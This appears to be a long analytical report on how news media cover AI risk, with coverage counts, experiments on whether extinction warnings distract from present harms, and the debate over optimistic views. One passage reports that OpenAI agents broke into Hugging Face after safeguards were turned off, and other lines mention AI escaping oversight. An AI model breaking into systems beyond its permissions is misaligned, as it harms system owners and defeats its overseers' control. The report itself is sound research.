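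*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a six-country study by the same three researchers, cannot confirm this share because it groups extinction with chatbot errors under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The study covers the same period and draws on the same news database, but uses a different set of seven categories. The category that includes extinction appeared in about 19 percent of the 12,385 articles that named a harm, which put it fourth, but that figure also counts stories about unreliable software. GPT-4o sorted harms much more accurately this time, with a score of 0.90.

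The six-country study is more useful for comparing American outlets by political leaning. Allaham and colleagues classified 69 of them using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse by malicious actors appeared in 43 percent of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI harms and 36 percent of left-leaning outlets' articles. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 26 percent of right-leaning outlets' articles and 37 percent of left-leaning outlets' articles. Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about discrimination and toxic content (36 percent, compared with 25 percent for left-leaning outlets), but they often meant discrimination against conservatives, or Google's Gemini depicting the Founding Fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of color and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a facial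 recognition error.

Right-leaning outlets also paid slightly more attention to extinction. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets, so it was a minor theme for both. Hansen (2026) concluded in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* that Fox News mainly presented AI risk as a threat from China, overreach by the left, and a matter of individual responsibility. These patterns may have changed since the two counts ended in October 2024, almost two years before President Trump called the danger a hoax and gave right-leaning outlets a reason to doubt it.

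### More criticism in 2026

The most recent count comes from CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for corporate communications departments. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) presents its analysis of 6,006 articles published from January to June 2026 by 500 leading news outlets across 45 national markets. Positive articles fell from 57 percent of the total in 2025 to 47 percent, while negative ones rose from 13 to 28 percent. The remainder, which CARMA divides into factual and balanced articles, fell from 30 to 25 percent. Positive coverage was still the largest category but no longer a majority, although Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* (2026) described it as one.

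By the summer of 2026, the press had apparently become a good deal more critical of AI, but little of the new negativity seems to have come from talk of extinction. The top four of the 16 AI narratives that CARMA tracked were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an AI arms race. "AI as an existential threat" was tracked too, but ranked lower. The negative headlines that Sanchis quotes concern topics such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military AI and the Pope's criticism of AI-directed warfare. AI systems escaping human oversight had been the leading risk in 2025 coverage, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it. Sanchis calls the coverage of risks "generally moderate rather than alarmist", though European outlets portrayed them as more severe than outlets elsewhere did.

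Company executives were also prominent, as in British coverage in 2018. They made up more than half of the leading commentators in CARMA's sample, and articles featuring chief executives were more positive than those featuring any other group.

The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. For 2025 CARMA analyzed 12,000 articles from 37 markets, so some of the change may come from adding markets and from comparing a full year with half a year. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) notes that positive coverage in 2025 jumped around product launches, conferences and investment announcements, so the timing of such events could also move the average. CARMA's report gives no coding rules or figures for how often coders agreed. It also ends with advice for public relations staff, who are more likely to buy help if they think the press is turning against AI. Its totals are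 almost certainly samples, because 12,000 articles a year from 500 outlets is only 24 per outlet. They can show that the positive share fell, but not whether editors published fewer positive stories.

A smaller study with a more transparent method found a similar balance. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) hand-coded 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. Judging each article by its headline and subheading, they rated 47 percent positive, 32 percent neutral and 21 percent negative. Trade publications were more positive than the national press. The three journalists published their codebook and data. But they excluded any article without a clear link to a Danish company, which would have removed most stories about AI and human extinction.

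A darker tone does not necessarily mean that AI is causing more harm relative to its use. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents rose roughly in proportion to all the AI-related events the monitor detected. If that was still true in early 2026, the change in CARMA's figures needs another explanation. The war between the United States and Iran may be one, since coverage of military AI surged after it began.

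### What the counts miss

The available figures for negative or alarming coverage range from 7 to 37 percent, largely because they measure different things:

| Study | What the coders read | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | British headlines, early 2023 | "Impending Danger" theme | 37% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Articles from three US dailies, 2021–22 | Costs outweigh benefits | 37% |
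| Sanchis | Articles from 45 markets, early 2026 | Negative tone | 28% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Danish headlines and subheadings, 2025 | Negative tone | 21% |
| Allaham and colleagues | Articles naming an AI harm, 27 countries, 2022–24 | Any mention of existential risk | 7% |

The two 37 percent figures measure very different things, since one covers headlines about danger and the other covers articles whose most common complaint was that AI performed badly.

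Tone is a poor measure of urgency. A report on a copyright lawsuit is negative, but it may give readers no reason to think that time is short. CARMA's "AI arms race" narrative probably includes many articles that are urgent but positive about AI. Tone also doesn't show how likely a downside is. The students who coded the American dailies treated a possible downside the same as a certain one, unless the article described it as unlikely. To measure urgency framing, coders would have to record severity, likelihood, nearness and calls for action separately.

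*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), by two researchers at the University of Málaga, comes closer to measuring alarm. It builds an "AI anxiety index" for European and American newspaper headlines using principal component analysis, which combines several related measurements into a single score. The index is meant to detect headlines that portray AI as a kind of alien, opaque and independent of people. It captures a portrayal that positive and negative labels miss, but a headline can make AI seem alien without suggesting that anything will happen soon.

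Close reading can also reveal alarm that a count would miss. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change, and presented its arrival as unavoidable. An article that does this may worry readers even if it gives equal space to harms and benefits. But close reading does not show how many such articles there were.

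A count of articles ignores prominence, and it also gives the most weight to the outlets that publish the most. In the American part of the six-country sample, Forbes supplied 836 articles and The New York Times 366, so Forbes influenced the results more than twice as much, regardless of audience size. The team could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles it had located, partly because of paywalls. If outlets that charge readers cover AI differently from free ones, the sample will misrepresent the news as a whole.

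Television is almost entirely missing from these studies. NBC's "Doomsday warning!" in September 2026 would not have counted in any of the samples in the table, and neither would Coxon's posts on X. Researchers rarely sample social video either. One exception is *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 21,773 items about language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024, including news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. The material was generally positive and became more so over time, and risks received less attention on TikTok and Reddit than in professional outlets. Health is one of AI's more hopeful subjects, so these results do not show how social media treats extinction, but they are a reason not to assume that social video is always more alarming than newspapers.

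CARMA's data stop in June 2026, and no known count covers the September warnings. The result of any such count would depend heavily on the period it covered. If every AI article from September 8 to 16 was alarming, and outlets ran twice as many AI articles as usual on those days, those articles would still make up only about 9 percent of AI coverage from July to December. They would barely change a half-year average, while a count of those days alone would find that all AI coverage was alarming.

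## Do warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

In the best experiments so far, people who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe did not become consistently less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. One of the three experiments found signs of a drop in concern, but the next did not. The evidence on newsrooms, funders and legislatures is weaker. It does not clearly show that warnings drew their attention away from present harms, but nobody has established what these institutions would have done without the warnings.

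### What the critics claim

In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal Nature published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price quotes the editors comparing talk of doom to "a magician's sleight of hand" that distracts from the real issues. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* attributes two main objections to the editors. They argued that the idea of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what to regulate.

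In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list harms they say policymakers neglect, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They call the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 toothless, and say the executives hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of stressing real ones. They argue that corporate labs justify this posturing with pseudoscientific research that misdirects regulators toward "imaginary scenarios". Their examples of junk science include a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4.

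After the warnings of September 2026, Lennard (2026) made the argument again in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calling talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She thinks this is true whatever the executives believe. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. If the warnings distracted from that opposition, it should have lost coverage or supporters after September 8, but Lennard does not check whether it did.

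The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He wants urgent legislation on fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright and deepfakes. He also objects to how the coverage assigned blame. Many reporters said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue", but Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. A story about rogue AI can therefore displace one about a company's poor security, even when both cover the same event. A count of topics would miss this because a coder would file both stories under the same incident.

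Some critics make milder or broader claims. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says the organization takes long-term risks seriously, but objects to the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence while existing models already need governing. *AI and the falling sky*, an ethics paper, says that a focus on AI extinction also draws attention away from AI's largest potential benefits and from existential risks unrelated to AI. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* partly blames reporters who invite predictions of disaster.

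Most of these critics care less about public concern than about news space, money and legislators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the distraction argument as a series of premises and lists four supposed effects of the warnings: more hype and investment, policy discussions dominated by executives who want to regulate themselves, public discussion that companies steer toward the future, and legislative proposals that focus on future AI. The list does not include a drop in how much ordinary people worry about bias or fraud.

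Some versions of the argument depend on psychology, however. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (BMJ, 2024) warns that doomsday talk makes other threats "appear trifling". On this view, misinformation and loss of privacy look minor beside the end of humanity, so people stop caring about them. An experiment can test whether this happens.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi ran such a test in 2024, in three studies with participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys. The first, on February 1, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded them in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that suit an argument.

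The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in the outlet's tone or politics.

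Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome was within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first study measured only capability, on a scale from 1 to 5. The second measured likelihood and impact from 1 to 10. The third measured all three, with capability on both scales.

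Reading the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. On the five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, and both results remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. On the ten-point scale, ratings rose by 0.31, but this result was not significant after the adjustment.

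The distraction hypothesis concerns what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate risks:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change from control group | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
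| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Only one adjusted result in the table meets that standard. In the first study, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm.

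The fall of 0.42 in the second study just misses the threshold, but it deserves attention because it appeared where we would expect it if the BMJ argument is right. If the threat of extinction makes bias seem trivial, people should rate bias as less important, even if they think it just as likely. But in the third study, more people answered the same question, and the rating rose slightly. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in the second study, but not a small one.

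The two studies could have disagreed by chance or because their designs differed. Half of the second study's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement per category, while those in the third study rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi reported no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary of the table.

Participants also rated immediate risks higher than existential ones on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes this as much greater worry about present risks. But the impact ratings were about the same for both. Someone who gives human extinction and biased decisions similar scores for impact is probably not using the scale to compare how many people would suffer. The impact ratings may therefore be too crude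 to show a contrast effect reliably, which weakens the evidence from both the fall in the second study and the absence of one in the third.

### What the experiments leave open

Participants read five headlines once and answered questions immediately afterwards. Someone who followed the news in September 2026 would have heard warnings for days from company heads, television anchors and the president. A single exposure in early 2024 is weak evidence about the effect of such repeated warnings, particularly because AI has since become far more capable and the warnings more specific.

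Neither the control group nor the extinction group read about present harms, so comparing them shows whether reading an extinction story lowers concern about those harms compared with reading no story. In a newspaper, an extinction story may replace one about a wrongful arrest. Readers then miss an article that might have raised their concern, even if the extinction story doesn't lower it. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about immediate risks would provide an estimate of that loss. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the article's main text reports no coefficient for that comparison.

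The results in the main text are also all ratings, which can stay high while a person's priorities change. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank outcomes in the first two studies. They also asked about other societal issues, measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether people signed it, and, in the second study, measured support for AI governance. These measures are closer to priorities and action than capability ratings are, but the main text doesn't report their results, so it doesn't show whether people who read extinction headlines were less willing to support action on bias.

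Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments also did not examine newsroom decisions. An editor could cut a series on hiring software to make room for coverage of extinction risk, even if readers remained as worried about hiring software as before.

### News space, searches and money

Existing counts of news coverage give the distraction hypothesis little support. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories of harm in the 27-country study. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that journalists focused more than academic researchers on tangible harms to society and less on technical failures. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD analysis of reported incidents that found growing coverage of synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, fraud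 and disruption to jobs. Even if warnings of extinction displaced some news about present harms, coverage of these subjects still grew.

Coverage of present harms grew, but it might have grown faster without the warnings. One informal analysis tried to address this problem using Google searches from January 2022 through the wave of warnings in spring 2023. It estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for other AI subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk, and so had some interest in finding that the warnings did not distract from present harms.

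Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually varied), searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.2, though the margin of error included zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, and searches for Bender by 0.4.

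Searches for Bender may have risen because reporters who cover a warning need someone to dispute it, and Bender is among the best-known people to call. The warnings may therefore give their critics publicity, although a critic who spends an interview rebutting claims about extinction has less time to discuss wage theft. The fall in searches for "copyright" is hard to interpret because most people who search for that word have no interest in AI. All the estimates depend on the assumption that no other event affected the searches for both subjects, but a lawsuit or a new product could easily have done so.

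Foundation funding for work on current harms also grew, at least in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so its annual support roughly quadrupled. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on current harms, but did not say over what period.

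These grants make it implausible that the warnings of spring 2023 caused donors to abandon present harms at once. But grants take months to arrange, so some may have been decided before the warnings. Funding for work on existential risk may also have grown faster, so that present harms received more money but a smaller share of the total. Figures from a few foundations in one year don't cover government research budgets or show where young researchers chose to work.

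### What legislators did

The first big test in government came in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI after a spring and summer of warnings about extinction. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangers from the most advanced models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had argued that stressing hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention from existing ones, but she still called the order "quite comprehensive". In Congress, members of both parties introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and privacy technology, though introducing a bill takes far less time than passing a law.

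The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality all at once. The organizers said they did not mean to minimize present harms, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. That division of labor is sensible if those other bodies do the work, but if they don't, the summit left present harms with less high-level attention than the companies' concerns received.

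American lawmakers did a good deal to address AI's present harms in 2025. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts how victims of deepfakes and their families campaigned in New Jersey, which made deceptive AI deepfakes a crime that April. The federal Take It Down Act followed in May. According to *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), it was the first federal statute to regulate both real and AI-generated intimate images. Many states also began to regulate chatbots by requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine or to add safeguards in areas such as therapy.

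Between March and July 2025, Kentucky, South Dakota, North Dakota, Montana, Nevada and Rhode Island also enacted laws requiring political campaigns to disclose certain AI content (*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, 2026). China adopted a labeling rule for synthetic content the same year (*Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, 2026). India has required online platforms to label such content prominently since February 2026, and the European Union has required disclosure of deepfakes since August 2026 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

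Lawmakers worried about the most advanced AI also succeeded that year, when California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the first American state law directed at developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. So legislators addressed both kinds of danger, at least across the country as a whole.

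These laws are only a partial answer to Hanna and Bender, because most of them deal with fake images, fake recordings and chatbots. Deepfakes have identifiable victims and an obvious wrongdoer, and politicians are among the targets. Wrongful arrests, housing discrimination and wage theft are harder to see, and solving them would often mean confronting police forces, landlords and employers. A legislature can therefore be very active on present harms and still neglect the ones these critics care about most. Extinction warnings need not be the reason for that neglect, since police departments and employers had influence over lawmakers long before anyone outside a small community talked about superintelligence.

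Timing is another reason for caution, because some of the later laws continued an older effort. Texas enacted a law against election deepfakes in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's success brought extinction into the headlines. A better test would check whether committees that held hearings on frontier AI then held fewer on discrimination than similar committees that did not. Arguments for institutional distraction have mostly used other evidence. *The Stories We Govern By* claims that narratives can narrow governments' options, based on manifesto-style texts from people worried about extinction, people who want faster AI, and critics of present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". Both claims are plausible, but an analysis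 of documents cannot show that a legislator dropped one bill to work on another.

### Can one worry strengthen another?

Some people who worry about extinction think warnings of catastrophe increase concern about present harms, contrary to the distraction hypothesis. A person who learns that AI might escape human control may become readier to believe that it misjudges job applicants. The rise in perceived capability in Hoes and Gilardi's first study fits this account, although the smaller rises in the third study could be due to chance. The opposing idea, that people have a "finite pool of worry", comes from research on climate change and other public concerns.

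The reinforcement argument also applies to politics. A rule that makes companies report incidents, accept outside audits or pay for damage can help with both fraud and loss of control, so campaigners on either issue have reason to support it. Partly for this reason, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, abandoned the distraction argument. He wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong about it and had dropped it more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published their results. He thought events had not supported the argument, either for individuals' opinions or for the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, people working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

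Shared rules can't address every harm, though. Banning the training of superintelligence wouldn't help someone denied a mortgage by a biased algorithm, and auditing mortgage software wouldn't keep a superintelligent system under control. A regulator with a fixed staff and budget must still choose between the two. Some of the people most worried about extinction also complain that their cause has suffered from its association with arguments over bias, which they say have made the Trump administration and its allies in Congress suspicious of the word "safety". That would mean concern about present harms was crowding out warnings of catastrophe, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

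In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the Nature editorial that people can worry about two things at once. They also argued that the two kinds of risk are linked. For example, if addictive algorithms worsen a mental health crisis, society will be less able to deal with any other threat. Hoes and Gilardi's results support the reply as it applies to public concern. It applies less well to a committee with little time, and Price later acknowledged that limited time and money force choices.

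### Is it a distraction if the danger is real?

Calling extinction warnings a distraction assumes that they deserve less attention than they get. Nobody would say that a truck crossing the road distracted a driver from the radio, because the truck deserved her attention. Whether extinction warnings deserve the attention they get depends on how likely the disaster is.

Price argues that even a very small chance of extinction from AI deserves attention. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. In January 1986 managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would damage the rocket's seals, and the shuttle Challenger exploded, killing its crew of seven. Because extinction would kill eight billion people, Price uses the stricter standard of commercial aviation, where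 he estimates about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is over a million times higher than that limit.

Price therefore argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because wrongly dismissing the danger may help to end humanity, while the opposite mistake wastes money and effort. He thinks that anyone who wants to set the issue aside needs to be nearly certain of being right, and that Nature's editors could not have been that certain.

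Ball says that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air", and that nobody asked how he had reached it. Price had anticipated this objection, arguing that people who manage new risks rarely have good statistics and must often rely on rough estimates from experts. That is true, but some experts' estimates are better than others, and reporters could still have asked Hubinger for his reasoning. To the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by inventing a big enough disaster, Price replies that society should rely on experts to filter out absurd claims, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

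If Price is right, existential risk deserves serious attention, but his principle does not establish how much, or which subjects should get less. The attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI. Nor would the principle excuse a regulator for ignoring a wrongful arrest that has already happened and is therefore certain. Lennard and Ball could accept that extinction is worth studying and still object that a week of front pages about it left no space for data centers or fraud. To test that objection, someone would have to count the stories that editors left out.

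## Do warnings leave less room for optimistic and moderate views?

The news still covers AI's benefits despite the warnings. Since 2022, the share of people worldwide who think AI products do more good than harm has grown, though so has the share who are nervous about them. Optimism fell in the United States, but most of the fall came by the summer of 2023, when chatbots and the warnings about them were both new.

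People who say that warnings crowd out optimism are making at least three separate complaints, each of which needs different evidence: that reporters neglect AI's benefits, that the public has no picture of a good future with AI, and that a debate between predictions of doom and salvation hides the positions in between.

### Do reporters neglect the benefits?

In *Journalism and AI*, an account of a meeting of journalists in Britain, Worsfold (2026) writes that AI is moving so fast that people know little about it, which makes warnings of a dystopian future more plausible. He calls this "a counsel of despair" and wants readers to notice the great strides others are making in putting AI to good use. The media scholar Charlie Beckett told the same meeting that recent technology had brought terrible things "but also wonderful things", such as giving journalists more power to find things out.

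One scholar interviewed by Chubb and colleagues suggested that such benefits rarely make the news because they are "usually very marginal" and many of them arise in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where few storytellers or members of the public spend any time. Another scholar called these "boring stories". An editor might therefore turn down an article about faster parcel delivery even if there were no warnings about extinction.

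Counts of coverage contradict the strong form of the claim that warnings crowd out optimistic views. Positive articles still outnumbered negative ones in early 2026, and Sanchis also found that opportunities made up 67 percent of all mentions of AI's opportunities and risks, down from 72 percent in 2025. But most of this good news was about business. Automation was the leading use of AI in the coverage, while health care accounted for about 5 percent and scientific research for 3 percent or less. Many readers may not regard automation as good news, since an announcement that benefits shareholders can threaten staff. About 11 percent of the coverage of chief executives and AI appeared in the context of layoffs, and 52 percent of those articles were negative.

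One can also argue that optimism about AI already gets too much promotion. According to Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts*, nearly a quarter of the advertisements during the 2026 Super Bowl either promoted AI or used it in their production. Companies also have public relations departments, and executives made up 55 percent of the leading commentators in CARMA's sample, compared with 14 percent for academics, 3 percent for NGOs and think tanks, and 1 percent for unions. Counting only news articles therefore understates how much optimism the public hears.

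Since industry also led AI coverage for years before ChatGPT, a run of urgent stories may bring the coverage closer to balance. Whether it does depends on how dangerous AI is, so no fixed share of good news is correct. If Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, coverage that is two-thirds about opportunities is too optimistic, but if the danger is imaginary, even a few extinction stories are too many. The advertising also seems to have persuaded few people, since Research!America reports that Americans lean toward seeing AI as a risk.

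### Is there a picture of a good future?

Chubb and colleagues interviewed scholars online in the summer of 2020 and asked which stories about AI were common and which were missing. The scholars thought that positive stories were either far too optimistic or treated AI as magic. Negative stories either were "existentially spectacular", with machines taking over, or described threats to the individual's job and safety. One scholar said the world was going through "a little bit of a 'story crisis'". Chubb and colleagues use "story crisis" in their title but doubt that "crisis" is the right word, since the shortage looks chronic. Another scholar said that very few young people have "stories of abundance, stories of leisure, stories of significant new freedom".

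More than half of the scholars wanted stories about AI in art and creative work, and almost all mentioned health. Others suggested personal tutors, nature conservation, and a phone with a "zen setting". They did not always want the same future. One scholar with very poor eyesight was eager for self-driving cars, which their partner hated.

The study does show that the complaint is older than the recent warnings. The scholars described a shortage almost three years before the open letter of March 2023, and they blamed science fiction, the media and big technology companies for it. But part of their case is now dated. Several regarded human-level AI as a subject for fiction, and one said that no existing system could do "anything like what most humans can do". Realistic stories today would have to allow for much more capable machines than these scholars had in mind.

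Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously have a related complaint, that their own side's warnings describe what the public must avoid but not what it could gain if things go well. A voter who hears only about danger may give up on the subject, or may support rules so strict that they also block useful medicine. A talented engineer may prefer building something to preventing something. People who argue this usually want to add hopeful stories alongside the warnings.

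The evidence for this argument comes mainly from other subjects, such as health. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) cites a review of health campaigns in which messages about gains did modestly better than messages about losses at getting people to exercise or protect themselves from skin cancer. The gain messages had little advantage in changing attitudes or intentions. Support for AI policy is an attitude, so the review gives only weak grounds for expecting hopeful stories to increase it.

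Optimistic accounts of the future may also be scarce because the people who could write them have chosen not to. Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the interesting discussion of humanity's long-range future was all on the political right, and that the left had "completely abdicated their role". Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, largely agrees, and argues that the left has persuaded itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. If he is right, hopeful left-wing visions of AI are scarce because few people on the left are writing them, and publishing fewer warnings would not change that.

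Survey questions are mostly about whether AI will be good or bad on balance, so the results can't settle whether people have a picture of a good future. They do suggest that the public has at least one hopeful picture, of better medical care. In American survey data from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 44 percent of adults expected AI to improve medical care over 20 years, while only 23 percent expected it to improve how people do their jobs. Among AI experts, the figures were 84 and 73 percent. The experts may know more about what is coming, but they had presented work at AI conferences, and so had chosen the field.

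### The missing quadrant

Complaints about a debate between extremes also began before the recent warnings. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) objected to a dominant vision in which autonomous machines outperform people in more and more fields. They preferred an older tradition of technology that adds to human creativity and cooperation. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security (2023) described factions that promote their views of AI "without acknowledging alternatives", so that each view looks inevitable.

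Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the most developed version. They place responses to AI on a chart with two axes. One is how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society. The other is how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the time organizations need to change:

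| | Gives bottlenecks little weight | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Technological determinism: superintelligence will sweep obstacles aside | The "missing" quadrant: AI is transformative, but institutions set the pace and need reform |
| **Gives AI's potential little weight** | No part in the argument | Defense of the status quo: technology must fit existing institutions |

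Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A defender of the status quo replies that the delay comes from clinical trials, which last for years, rather than from discovering drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think this reply is correct but incomplete. They want to ask whether trials could be faster, for example by doing some testing in computer simulations, and what would have to change at the agencies that approve drugs.

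They think few people ask such questions because each of the other positions makes them seem pointless. If superintelligence is all-powerful, nobody needs to reform a drug regulator, and if existing institutions can't change, there is no point in trying. They say the result is polarization between people who understand the technology and people who understand the bottlenecks.

The chart puts predictions of doom and salvation in the same corner. Kapoor and colleagues find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics share the determinism of its chief executives and try to keep society safe mainly by slowing the improvement of AI. Amodei, for example, wrote both the September 2026 essay that called for a slower pace and an earlier one predicting that AI would compress a century of progress into a few years. A news program that sets an optimistic executive against a frightened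 researcher may therefore feature two people who largely agree about how powerful AI will be.

The missing position also isn't a midpoint between hope and fear. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They study the prospect of AI that automates AI research, though they found that expert reviewers rejected the papers written by current agents. They don't automatically side with caution, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

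They give little evidence that the quadrant is sparse. They do not count articles, organizations or experts, and they acknowledge that others already work in it. They were also announcing a new research organization, STABL, which gave them a reason to stress the gap it would fill. They were writing about a shortage of thinking and research, which warnings in the news could have caused only indirectly.

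There are some signs that positions of this kind get less publicity. The magazine Prospect described an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, as important but "much less hyped" than the predictions of AI "prophets". The essay compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as something like a separate species. But nine in ten of the newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied were about the present, so the contest between extremes belongs much more to the debate about AI's future than to everyday news.

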